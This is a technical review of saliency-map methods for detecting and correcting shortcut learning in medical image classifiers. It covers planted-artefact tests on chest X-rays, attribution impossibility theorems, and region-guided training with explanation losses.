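*When Explanations Lie*, a 2026 teaching notebook on medical imaging from the MICCAI Educational Challenge, gives a simple example of this procedure, using a small network trained on children's chest X-rays of 64 by 64 pixels. Each training image has a bright square 8 pixels wide, in the top left corner if the image shows pneumonia and in the bottom right if it is normal. The network classified all the marked test images correctly but only 67.1% of the unmarked ones. Painting over the corners of one pneumonia image lowered the predicted probability of pneumonia from almost 1 to 0.40.

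In the notebook's results for that image, the square contained 57% of the map's total value for integrated gradients, 27% for SmoothGrad, 26% for the vanilla gradient and 2% for Grad-CAM. The square covers 1.6% of the image, so Grad-CAM's share is barely more than a uniform map would put there. According to the notebook, this is because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. Occlusion, which hides one patch at a time and records how far the probability falls, put nearly 100% of its value in the square.

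Grad-CAM still had a better deletion score on this image (0.78) than the three pixel-level gradient methods (0.86 to 0.90), so a moderately good deletion score did not mean that the map had found the shortcut. These figures come from one image and one small network. They illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

### Planted artefacts in chest radiographs

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, ran a larger test on CheXpert. They trained ResNet-50 networks to detect an enlarged heart and planted one of three artefacts in the positive images: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part. The share of positive images with the artefact ranged from 0% to 100% and was the same in training and testing. As this share increased, the AUROC rose to almost 1, so the usual measure of performance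 did not reveal the problem.

The researchers calculated what fraction of the artefact's pixels were among the top 10% of pixels in each map. They scored only images whose predicted class changed when the artefact was added or removed, so the network relied on it in every scored case. They also compared the maps of the same image with and without the artefact. The two maps should have differed because the prediction had changed.

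SHAP was the best of the five post-hoc methods. The version tested hides groups of neighboring pixels in various combinations and averages the effects on the output. It worked extremely well for the tag but poorly for the bright lines, probably because the small tag fits inside one group of pixels, while a long line spans several. The two gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, did poorly. Guided backpropagation highlighted the artefact about as much whether or not the network had learned to use it.

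Attri-Net, a network that classifies images from its own maps, gave the most balanced results. It was also the only method whose maps showed the bright lines in a form people could easily read.

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for detecting when a model relies on spurious correlations. In their tests, both methods often highlighted the right pixels, but the researchers already knew which pixels those were. They left tests with human readers for future work.

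### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such explanations can reveal a shortcut when the user does not know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In each task, they linked one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

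To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the class linked to the cue. They then counted how often the prediction switched to that class. A network counted as relying on the cue if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time. Networks used for comparison had to switch less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

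They tested the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. The next table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays. Each number is an SSIM, the similarity measure from the weight randomization tests. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

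| Maps compared | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the tag, tagged image; ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Network ignores the tag, tagged image; ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, so a user who suspected the tag could have found supporting evidence. But the second row shows that the maps also marked the tag, somewhat less clearly, when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, the vanilla gradient map was closer to the ideal for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). Some of this similarity may come from the measure, because any map that is dark over most of the image resembles an ideal map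 that is dark everywhere except the tag.

The third row represents a user who does not suspect the tag and looks only at untagged images. If the two networks' maps look alike, this user cannot detect the fault from them. The maps were clearly alike for guided backpropagation. The other three methods produced rather different maps for the two networks, so the result is less decisive than the paper's conclusion suggests. However, the repeatability tests on radiographs showed that separately trained networks often have different maps anyway, and a user normally has only one network to inspect.

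With the blurred background, none of the map methods reliably revealed the reliance, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The researchers also tested TCAV, which does not produce a heatmap. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as "hospital tag", and TCAV checks whether the class score changes when the network's activations move in the direction that represents that concept. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur. Testing only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, did not reveal that the network relied on a tag.

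In another experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one group about possible shortcuts. When the classifier relied on a shortcut, the median rating in both groups was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps. Only informed participants who saw TCAV results tended to reject the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

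The maps may therefore have made people more cautious, but a median of 3 is the middle of the scale. Even people who knew about possible shortcuts did not reject the faulty classifier on the basis of the maps.

Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone checking for a visible shortcut to choose images that contain it and make maps for the class it is linked to. For a suspected chest drain, that means making "pneumothorax" maps for patients with drains. But someone who suspects the drain can also erase it from the images and see whether the pneumothorax score changes, which tests reliance directly.

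### Local and diffuse cues

A tag or a drain is a local cue that occupies a definite part of the image. Overall contrast, scanner type and the patient's sex can be diffuse cues, with traces across much of the image. A heatmap assigns importance to positions, so it can locate a local cue, but even a faithful heatmap can't identify a diffuse one.

For example, suppose a classifier's logit is twice the average brightness of the pixels. Every pixel has the same influence, so the vanilla gradient map is even. The map is right, but a reader cannot tell from it that brightness is the cue. A classifier that gives higher scores to darker images would have the same map, because the map shows only each gradient's size, not its sign.

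A classifier that relies on contrast could be more misleading. Let the logit be the variance of the *N* pixel values, (1/*N*) Σᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)², where *m* is their average. The gradient at pixel *i* is then

2(*x*ᵢ − *m*)/*N*.

The map is brightest where the image is much darker or lighter than average. On a chest X-ray, those areas would include air and bone, so a radiologist might conclude that the classifier was examining the lungs and ribs, even though the classifier responds only to how widely the pixel values vary.

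The blurred background in the dog and X-ray experiments lies between these cases. It has a location, but even a map that correctly marked the background would not show whether the network used the blur or something visible there. People may also be unable to see the cue at all. For instance, networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain MRI, which clinicians generally can't do reliably.

### What a theorem rules out

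Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed mathematically why some maps cannot guarantee an answer about reliance. The paper appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024. It covers every method with two properties:

- *Completeness*, as in integrated gradients, means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average over several baselines.
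- *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, *f*(*x*) = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ), each feature receives the score it would have if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients, Expected Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The question is how the output changes when feature *j* moves by up to some distance *δ* from its current value. For example, does the output respond at all if the pixels of a watermark become a little brighter? The user may apply any rule that turns the feature's score into a yes or no, including one that involves a coin toss. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering yes for any model that responds, and its specificity is its lowest probability of answering no for any model that does not. The theorem is

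specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignored the map and tossed a coin would do just as well, with 0.5 for both.

The proof assumes that some of the feature's baseline values lie outside the range of changes being asked about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with straight-line behavior outside it, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Under these assumptions, one can leave a model unchanged near the image and adjust it elsewhere until the feature gets any desired score.

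For example, suppose a model has a single feature with a current value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and we want to know how changes of up to 0.2 in that feature affect the output. Because it is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal *f*(1) − *f*(0).

| Model | Output between 0.8 and 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *f*(*x*) = 0 everywhere | constant | 0 |
| *f*(*x*) = 5(*x* − 1) from 0.8 to 1.2, then a straight line to 0 at *x* = 0 | rises from −1 to 1 | 0 |
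| *f*(*x*) = 1 from 0.8 upward, then a straight line to 0 at *x* = 0 | constant | 1 |

A model that ignores small changes can score 0 or 1, and a model that responds strongly to them can also score 0.

The result concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, so it does not imply that every integrated gradients map is wrong. It also concerns changes that leave at least some features short of their baseline values. In the one-feature example, the score gives the exact effect of replacing the feature with its baseline. Erasing a drain completely may be closer to that replacement than to a slight brightening.

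Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem the theorem describes also arises in trained networks. On three collections of small images, neither integrated gradients nor SHAP did much better than chance at identifying which pixels a network was sensitive to. But the experiment included no medical images, and it treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas a hospital tag contains many pixels that change together.

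The theorem does not automatically cover Grad-CAM, which scores cells of an internal grid instead of input features, discards negative values, and generally does not produce scores that add up to the difference in the model's output between the image and a baseline. The theorem also does not cover the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, but all three performed close to chance in the same image experiments. The vanilla gradient has a guarantee for sufficiently small changes, but this helps little with a drain whose effect appears only when it is removed.

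*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together, which suggests that part of the problem is giving every pixel its own score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels, and the user wants to know whether changing them by 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs detect such a response over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Testing one specific change, such as erasing the watermark, takes far fewer runs, but the user has to think of that change first.

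### When maps do reveal a shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, one of the methods the theorem covers, to find the left-right markers in COVID-19 radiographs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they used the maps to identify a possible cue and then tested it by swapping the markers between images.

Other maps have also exposed shortcuts. In a well-known early example, LIME showed that a network identified wolves by the snow behind them. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in which many methods detected a planted background in a task of telling birds from dogs. In all these cases, the cue was visible in the images that people examined.

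*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from networks that do and do not rely on a planted cue, without assuming that the user knows the cue. The explanations often contained substantial information about this reliance, but users often could not see it. This fits the third row of the hand X-ray table, where three methods gave different maps for the two networks even though the tag was absent.

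As *ExSum* (2022) points out, someone who claims that a model relies on a watermark usually means that it tends to do so whenever a watermark is present. A single heatmap describes only one image, which is another reason to use statistics on many maps.

### Comparing maps across a whole test set

OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduced, turns this idea into a test. One of their experiments asked whether a network that detects pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, relied on the patient's sex. It works as follows:

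1. Take the network under test and train two others, one to detect effusion from data balanced by sex and one to predict sex.
2. Make a Grad-CAM map of every test image with each network, divide the maps into blocks, and rank the blocks by importance.
3. Take each block's median rank across the test set, which gives one profile per network.
4. Remove from the profiles of the tested network and the sex network whatever the balanced network's profile can predict, and correlate what remains.

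A high correlation means that the tested network departs from the balanced one in the same places that matter for predicting sex.

The researchers trained the tested networks on 4,975 CheXpert images of women with effusion, 4,975 of men without it, and only 25 each of women without it and men with it. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for a ResNet-50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for an Inception v3, depending on how they divided the image. As they added more images of the two rare groups to the training data, the correlation fell toward zero, and accuracy rose in the group where it was lowest.

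The study also shows that finding sex in a network's activations does not establish that the network relies on it. A simple classifier recovered sex about equally well from the activations of the tested ResNet-50 (AUROC 0.924) and the balanced network (0.909), but the balanced network was much more accurate in its worst group.

OSCAR can find a pattern that people can't see in individual images. However, the user must suspect that the model relies on sex, have each patient's sex recorded, and have enough data to train a network on a balanced set. The images also have to be roughly aligned, so that a given block shows the same part of the body in each. A user with the same labels could simply measure accuracy separately for men and women with and without effusion. OSCAR mainly adds the location of the cue, which is of limited use if the cue is spread across the image.

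On the chest X-rays, the blocks that contributed to the correlation were spread widely. Achara and colleagues suggest that shadows from breast tissue may be part of the reason, but they say they can't be certain because effusions also appear in different places.

They tested the locations by weakening the suspect areas in the network's last feature maps and strengthening the areas linked to the task. For a ResNet-50 that had learned to use gender to predict hair color in photographs of faces, this raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. Randomly shifted versions of the same weights gave an average of 21.1%. On the chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% for the ResNet-50 and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for the Inception v3. The test therefore supports the locations in faces much better than those in chest X-rays.

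The test may also overstate the statistical significance of the correlations. It shuffles the blocks as if they were interchangeable, but neighboring blocks tend to have similar ranks because a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map of a 224-pixel image stretches 49 numbers over 64 or more blocks. Two smooth maps can therefore correlate by chance more often than shuffled maps do.

### Tracing an error to the training images

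A model can make an error because a cue it relies on is missing from the image. For example, a classifier can overlook a collapsed lung because the patient has no chest drain. A heatmap cannot highlight a missing cue, and neither can a comparison of many heatmaps.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, recreated this situation with photographs of sheep and cows. They put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep, and the network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. In one such test image, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, so the map did not reveal the cause of the error.

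Their method instead makes a heatmap of a training image. It computes the gradient of the error with respect to the network's weights for the training image and for the test image, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. This measures how similarly training on each image would change the weights. The heatmap shows how sensitive this similarity is to each pixel of the training image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

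A second experiment varied the share of dog training images with an added colored square from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network more often classified ships with the square as dogs, and more of the strongest values in the heatmaps for training images fell inside the square.

The user can apply this method without suspecting the cue or finding a test image that contains it, but needs the network's weights and the training images, which a hospital using a commercial model may not have. A person must also notice that the highlighted feature is irrelevant, which is easy for a red square but harder for a difference in contrast. Bacha and George did not test it on medical images, so it is not yet known whether the method would trace a missed pneumothorax to the drains in the training data.

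## How can a model be trained to keep its saliency map on the marked region?

In region guidance, someone marks the relevant part of a training image, such as the edge of a collapsed lung, and the training program adds a penalty when the saliency map highlights other places:

total loss = classification loss + *α* × explanation loss.

The explanation loss measures how far the map strays from the marked region, and *α* sets its weight. The finished classifier needs no marks.

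### The original penalty

The idea goes back to *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). One of its motivating cases was a model that predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Patients with asthma had done better in the training records because they had received better care.

Their map is a version of the vanilla gradient. For image *n* and pixel *d*, the mark *A*ₙ(*d*) is 1 if the pixel should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The explanation loss is

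Σₙ Σ_d (*A*ₙ(*d*) · ∂/∂*x*ₙ(*d*) Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)²,

where *p*ₙₖ is the predicted probability of class *k*. An image without marks adds nothing to this sum, so people can mark some images and leave the rest. The researchers chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant places rather than enlarge them in relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. It should even be small when the model is already certain.

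One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a gray square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square gave away the digit, and in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, a network classified 55% of the test images correctly, compared with 96% when it was trained and tested on digits without squares. Penalizing gradients inside the squares raised accuracy to about 96%. Because the shades in the test images were random, this improvement shows that the penalty changed the network's predictions as well as its saliency map.

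Developers normally choose settings such as the penalty's weight by accuracy on held-out images, but if those images contain the same shortcut, the best accuracy may come from using it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising the weight until the two losses are about equal, which happened at a weight of 1,000 in most of their experiments. A weight ten times larger or smaller made little difference, but a far larger one made the network's predictions no better than random guesses.

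### The cost of differentiating a gradient

Training follows the gradient of the loss, so if the loss contains a gradient, the program must compute the gradient of a gradient. For example, a model with one input *x* and one weight *w* might compute *z* = *wx*². Its gradient with respect to the input is 2*wx*, and squaring that gives a penalty of 4*w*²*x*². To reduce the penalty, the program differentiates it with respect to *w* and gets 8*wx*². This calculation depends on how the input gradient changes with *w*, which is a second-order derivative.

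In a deep network, this procedure is called double backpropagation. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes the forward and backward passes as one network of twice the depth, which the program must then backpropagate through. For a network with *L* layers, Etmann counts 2*L* − 1 of the most compute-intensive operations in an ordinary training step and 5*L* − 2 in a step with a general gradient penalty. Some penalties need only 4*L* − 1. With 16 layers, the counts are 31, 78 and 63.

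The slowdown in practice can be larger. The table shows training steps per second and memory use for three networks on batches of 16 images, as measured in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2024).

| Training method | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 12.1; 4.4 GB | 38.5; 2.5 GB | 11.6; 4.4 GB |
| Ross penalty | 2.6; 9.7 GB | 12.5; 3.2 GB | 3.0; 9.2 GB |
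| Activation penalty | 11.8; 4.4 GB | 36.7; 2.5 GB | 12.0; 4.5 GB |

The activation penalty in the last row is their own method. It penalizes the sum of the network's activations, across several layers, at positions marked as irrelevant. The forward pass already produces these activations, so the method needs no second-order derivatives. It is also stricter than a gradient penalty, because it discourages any response at the position of a hospital tag, even if the output does not depend on the tag.

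Guidance based on Grad-CAM can use a different computational shortcut. The map's channel weights are averaged gradients, and many programs treat them as constants when they differentiate the penalty. Training then accounts for how an update changes the activations but ignores how it changes the channel weights. With a pooling head, the full derivative takes little extra computation, because the channel weights are just the class weights divided by the number of cells. Keeping the full derivative lets the penalty adjust the class weights too.

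Some saliency methods take a lot of computation just to produce a map, even before the map is differentiated for training. Integrated gradients, for example, needs many gradient calculations per image. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) avoided this by using a special type of network that gives the exact result in one backward pass. When a photograph contained several kinds of object, they also guided the map for only one kind at a time, chosen at random.

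### Penalizing the share outside the box

In October 2026, Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, applied a simple penalty to chest X-rays. For each finding that is present and has a radiologist's box, the program does the following:

1. It computes the Grad-CAM map for that finding and rescales it to run from 0 to 1.
2. It discards all values below 0.5.
3. It divides the retained saliency inside the box by all the retained saliency and subtracts the result from 1.

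Suppose three cells remain, with values of 0.9 and 0.6 inside the box and 0.5 outside. The penalty is

1 − (0.9 + 0.6)/(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 1 − 1.5/2.0 = 0.25.

Only the relative sizes matter here, even though the highest value in a rescaled map would be 1. The network can lower the penalty by highlighting the box more strongly or the area outside it less. If the outside value falls just below 0.5, the program discards it and the penalty drops to 0.

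This penalty allows saliency to fall anywhere in the box. A rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue, and a network that had to highlight the whole rectangle would learn to highlight that tissue too. Rao and colleagues compared four penalties on photographs and favored a very similar one, which uses the share of positive saliency inside the box, without a cutoff. Some older penalties push the map to fill the box evenly. One of them, a form of cross-entropy, rewards saliency inside the box but does not penalize saliency outside it, so it does not directly discourage shortcuts.

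### Fourteen findings with separate masks

A chest X-ray often shows several findings at once. If a program merged all the boxes into one mask, a map for an enlarged heart could score well even if it highlighted fluid around the lungs. Faruqui and Dubey therefore gave every finding its own map and mask. They averaged the penalties within each finding before averaging across findings, so common findings did not dominate.

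They used 15,000 VinDr-CXR images with boxes for 14 findings, including 12,000 images for training and 1,500 for testing. They trained one convolutional network (EfficientNet-B1) and three transformers, varying *α* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The program kept the full second-order derivatives only for EfficientNet-B1 and treated the channel weights as constants for the transformers.

The next table compares training without guidance (*α* = 0) and with the strongest guidance (*α* = 1). Micro-F1 combines the share of the model's positive decisions that are right with the share of present findings that it detects, both pooled over all findings. Mean average precision measures how well the model ranks patients for each finding, averaged over the findings. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

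| Network | Share of saliency inside boxes | Micro-F1 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 | 0.539 → 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 | 0.621 → 0.666 |

Guidance changed the maps greatly, and the weakest setting, *α* = 0.1, produced most of the change. At that setting, the share inside the boxes was already 0.553 for EfficientNet-B1 and 0.433 for ViT-B/16. Guidance helped least where a box was much smaller than one Grad-CAM cell, as with pleural thickening. In some Swin-B maps for enlarged hearts, the highlight extended onto the black padding around the X-ray.

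The changes in classification were small and mixed. The researchers trained each of the 44 configurations only once, so how much scores vary between identical runs is unknown. Among the guided versions of a single network, micro-F1 varied by about 0.02 to 0.04, which is as large as any micro-F1 change in the table. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so a shortcut that worked in training would probably still work on them. Stable scores therefore do not show what the networks relied on. Faruqui and Dubey say that their results do not by themselves establish causal faithfulness.

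### Choosing a score to explain

In May 2026, the same researchers had compared different versions of the explanation loss in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026). They trained 224 DenseNet-121 networks on VinDr-CXR, each to detect one of seven findings. They treated the boxes as noisy annotations because a box can include a lot of normal tissue and miss part of the disease.

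Each network had two outputs, a logit *z*₁ for disease and a logit *z*₀ for no disease. Grad-CAM needs a single number to differentiate, and the researchers tried seven:

- the difference *z*₁ − *z*₀, its absolute value and its square
- the same three versions of the difference between the two probabilities
- the disease logit *z*₁ alone.

Accuracy was similar for most of these scores, but the maps differed. Scores based on logits put more saliency inside the boxes than scores based on probabilities, and the squared logit difference was the most consistent. The disease logit alone did badly. This makes sense because adding the same amount to both logits leaves the prediction unchanged, so *z*₁ can contain evidence that has no effect on the prediction. The October networks didn't have this problem because they had only one logit per finding.

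The advantage of logits over probabilities is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that probabilities have small gradients because they level off near 0 and 1. But with two classes, the difference between the probabilities equals tanh((*z*₁ − *z*₀)/2), so its gradient is that of the logit difference multiplied by one positive number, which rescaling the map removes. The same is true of the squares and absolute values whenever *z*₁ is the larger logit. So six of the seven scores should give the same map, apart from rounding, for diseased patients whom the network classifies correctly. The differences must come from misclassified patients, rounding when gradients are tiny, or chance variation between runs.

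The study's results on the strength of guidance, *α*, don't depend on this comparison. As *α* rose from 0.25 to 1, a larger share of the total saliency fell inside the boxes, but the maps overlapped fewer of them. Median accuracy stayed about the same, while the mean fell slightly and the results varied more. In the one training run shown in detail, for fluid around the lungs, guidance lowered the best validation accuracy by about 1%.

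Maps from ordinary training touched many boxes simply because they spread over much of the image. A developer who wants every lesion highlighted may therefore prefer weaker guidance than one who wants the highlights to stay off healthy tissue.

### Penalizing only a dominant background

Locus, a method from July 2026, is more lenient. Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, mark the relevant organ or lesion automatically and compare the map's average value inside the mask with its average value outside. The penalty is

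max(0, average outside − average inside).

The penalty is 0 if the averages are 0.3 inside and 0.2 outside, and 0.1 if they are reversed. The researchers wanted to avoid penalizing useful context and to tolerate inaccurate masks.

The rule permits a lot of saliency in the background. Suppose the mask covers a quarter of the image, and the average saliency is 0.3 inside it and 0.2 outside. Weighted by area, the saliency is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 inside and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 outside. Two thirds of the saliency lies outside the mask, yet the penalty is 0. Faruqui and Dubey's penalty, without its cutoff, would be 0.67.

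Hossain and colleagues tested Locus with three convolutional networks on six datasets, including skin photographs, X-rays, tissue slides and heart MRI. Locus raised accuracy over ordinary training in all 18 combinations, by 1.1 to 9.6 percentage points. In every case, it also beat training on images with the background blacked out. For a ResNet on skin lesions, blacking out the background lowered accuracy from 84.0% with ordinary training to 76.9%, while Locus raised it to 86.5%.

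The main results don't include variation between repeated runs, which matters when differences are as small as those in a smaller test on breast ultrasound. Accuracy in that test was 86.73% without guidance and 87.76%, 85.71%, 87.76%, 86.73% and 87.76% as the penalty weight increased. These figures match 84, 85 or 86 correct answers out of 98, so each guided result may differ from the unguided one by at most one image. The evidence that Locus improved the maps is mostly example pictures.

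### Who marks the regions

Radiologists are the obvious people to mark the regions, but their time is expensive. Boxes take much less time to draw than exact outlines, and Rao and colleagues found that guiding models with boxes on photographs still worked when only 1% of the training images had them, or when the boxes were too large. In an experiment by Ross and colleagues with tiny colored images, marking about 5% of the images was enough to make a network switch from one valid rule to another. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 marked images (0.2% of the total) were enough.

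Segmentation models can outline anatomy without a radiologist. Locus uses existing ones, such as Medical SAM3, that take a text prompt like "lungs". Given a whole chest X-ray, the model often outlined only one lung, so the researchers cut the image into patches, prompted the model on each and merged the results. Outlines still failed where contrast was low or where hair and ruler marks covered a skin lesion.

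Choosing the prompt also requires medical judgment. For a tumor slide, it may be unclear whether the tissue around the tumor is relevant. For a pneumothorax classifier, a lung mask would exclude a marker in the corner of the image but not the part of a chest drain that lies over the lung. Region guidance with that mask would not train the network to use the lung edge rather than the drain beside it.

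A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can judge regions from a written description. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, used one to correct classifiers that had already learned a shortcut:

1. An expert describes in a few words how to recognize each class.
2. The program picks the training images on which the classifier is most confident, because shortcuts are often easy to learn.
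3. It makes a saliency map of each image and divides the highlighted areas into clusters.
4. The vision-language model compares each cluster with the expert's description and states whether it is relevant.
5. The program turns the irrelevant clusters into a mask and continues training with the Ross penalty.

One test used knee X-rays in which hospital tags appeared on 50% of healthy knees but 2.5% of arthritic ones. Selecting images with confident predictions helped to find the problem, since 56% of them contained a tag, compared with 25% of a random sample. The next table shows how the choice of language model affected the outcome. A verdict counts as correct if a cluster that the language model flagged as irrelevant contained part of a tag. The worst group is arthritic knees with a tag, and the rise in accuracy is an average over seven runs.

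| Language model | Correct verdicts | Rise in worst-group accuracy | Price per million input tokens, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points | $0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points | $2.50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points | $1.25 |

The better model was also cheaper than the one the researchers had used for most of their work, so cost is unlikely to remain the main obstacle to automatic marking. But a tag is easy to identify because it plainly isn't part of a knee. Koebler and colleagues did not expect the language model to judge which part of the knee mattered, and they acknowledge that experts may struggle to describe what they recognize by experience.

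A small set of clean images can replace the written description. Zhang, Williams and Toni trained a "teacher" network on images without misleading tags. They then used the teacher to make saliency maps of the remaining images and marked the unhighlighted areas as irrelevant. A clean set 1% the size of the main one produced useful marks for chest X-rays, but the results for knee images depended on the network.

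Ross and colleagues also tried training without marks. They trained one network, then trained a second with a penalty on gradients in the places where the first network's were largest, so the second had to learn a different rule. On the digits with gray squares, the second network already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits. An expert still has to decide which of the resulting networks uses the right evidence.

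### When the target is also the measure

Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM both to guide their networks during training and to measure the result. Fel and colleagues write that such a model "is optimized against the very instrument used to observe it". The rise from 0.140 to 0.625 was therefore to be expected. It shows that training had the effect the penalty was designed to produce, on new images as well as the training images.

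The number can improve while the shortcut stays. For example, suppose a network has a pooling head, so that each cell's value in the map is proportional to its contribution to the logit. The lung edge is inside the box and the drain is outside it.

| | Lung edge | Drain | After rescaling | Penalty | Share inside box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before guidance | 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| After guidance | 5 | 2 | 1 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 |

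The drain's rescaled value is now below the cutoff of 0.5, so the penalty disappears. The lung edge adds more to the logit than before, which is an improvement, but the drain still adds exactly as much as it did. In a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax, the drain would push the model toward a false positive just as strongly.

The network could also carry the drain's signal into the box in its later layers, because a cell or patch inside the box can draw on pixels well outside it. The map would then highlight that signal without penalty. A different saliency method would provide a more independent check, but many such methods share this weakness. Erasing the drain from the image tests the model without depending on any map.

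## Does training on marked regions change the model or only its map?

An explanation loss constrains the saliency map computed for each training image. But what the model relies on depends on how its output would change if the image changed, so the loss can fall to zero while the classifier still uses a chest drain in its predictions.

### Flat at every training image

Suppose a classifier's pneumothorax logit contains the term 4(3*d*² − 2*d*³), where *d* is the brightness of a chest drain. Every training image has either no drain (*d* = 0) or a fully bright one (*d* = 1). The gradient of the term is 24*d*(1 − *d*).

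| Drain brightness *d* | Added to the logit | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |

A penalty on the gradient at the drain is zero for every training image, yet adding a drain raises the logit by 4, enough to move the predicted probability from 12% to 88%. This is the saturation problem again, but training with the penalty now encourages it.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows this effect in a small network with two input features, one of which it was meant to ignore. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues made the network insensitive to that feature at the training points, but elsewhere the boundary between the classes still curved as the feature changed. Only strong smoothing of the whole network straightened the boundary.

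The researchers also proved a version of this for Gaussian processes, a flexible family of curves for fitting data. Even if the slope along the forbidden feature is zero at every training point, the fitted curve still varies with that feature unless the family is very smooth. But smoothing also weakens the response to features the model should use, such as the lung edge.

A network can also lower a gradient penalty by shrinking all its gradients. Heo and colleagues tested this on images that were half digit and half misleading cue. After training with the Ross penalty, the typical gradient in the misleading half was 0.0023, still about a quarter of the gradient in the digit half. When the cue pointed to a wrong digit, accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 15.1% without the penalty, so the penalty greatly reduced the network's reliance on the cue but did not remove it. A network cannot lower a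 penalty on the share of saliency outside a box by shrinking every value equally, because the share stays the same.

Faruqui and Dubey compute their penalty only for findings that are present, so a patient with a chest drain but no pneumothorax never contributes to the pneumothorax penalty. The ordinary classification loss still discourages a false positive in that case, but only if the training data contain enough such patients.

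Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that researchers have also altered saliency maps without a matching change in predictions. Their own study, from November 2026, measured how much region guidance changes the model and how much it changes the map.

### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

Dembinsky and colleagues pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to recognize ten kinds of item. They added one of three shortcuts: a colored square in the upper left corner, a type of background, or a color cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. It matched just as often in one test set, but only by chance (10% of the time) in another.

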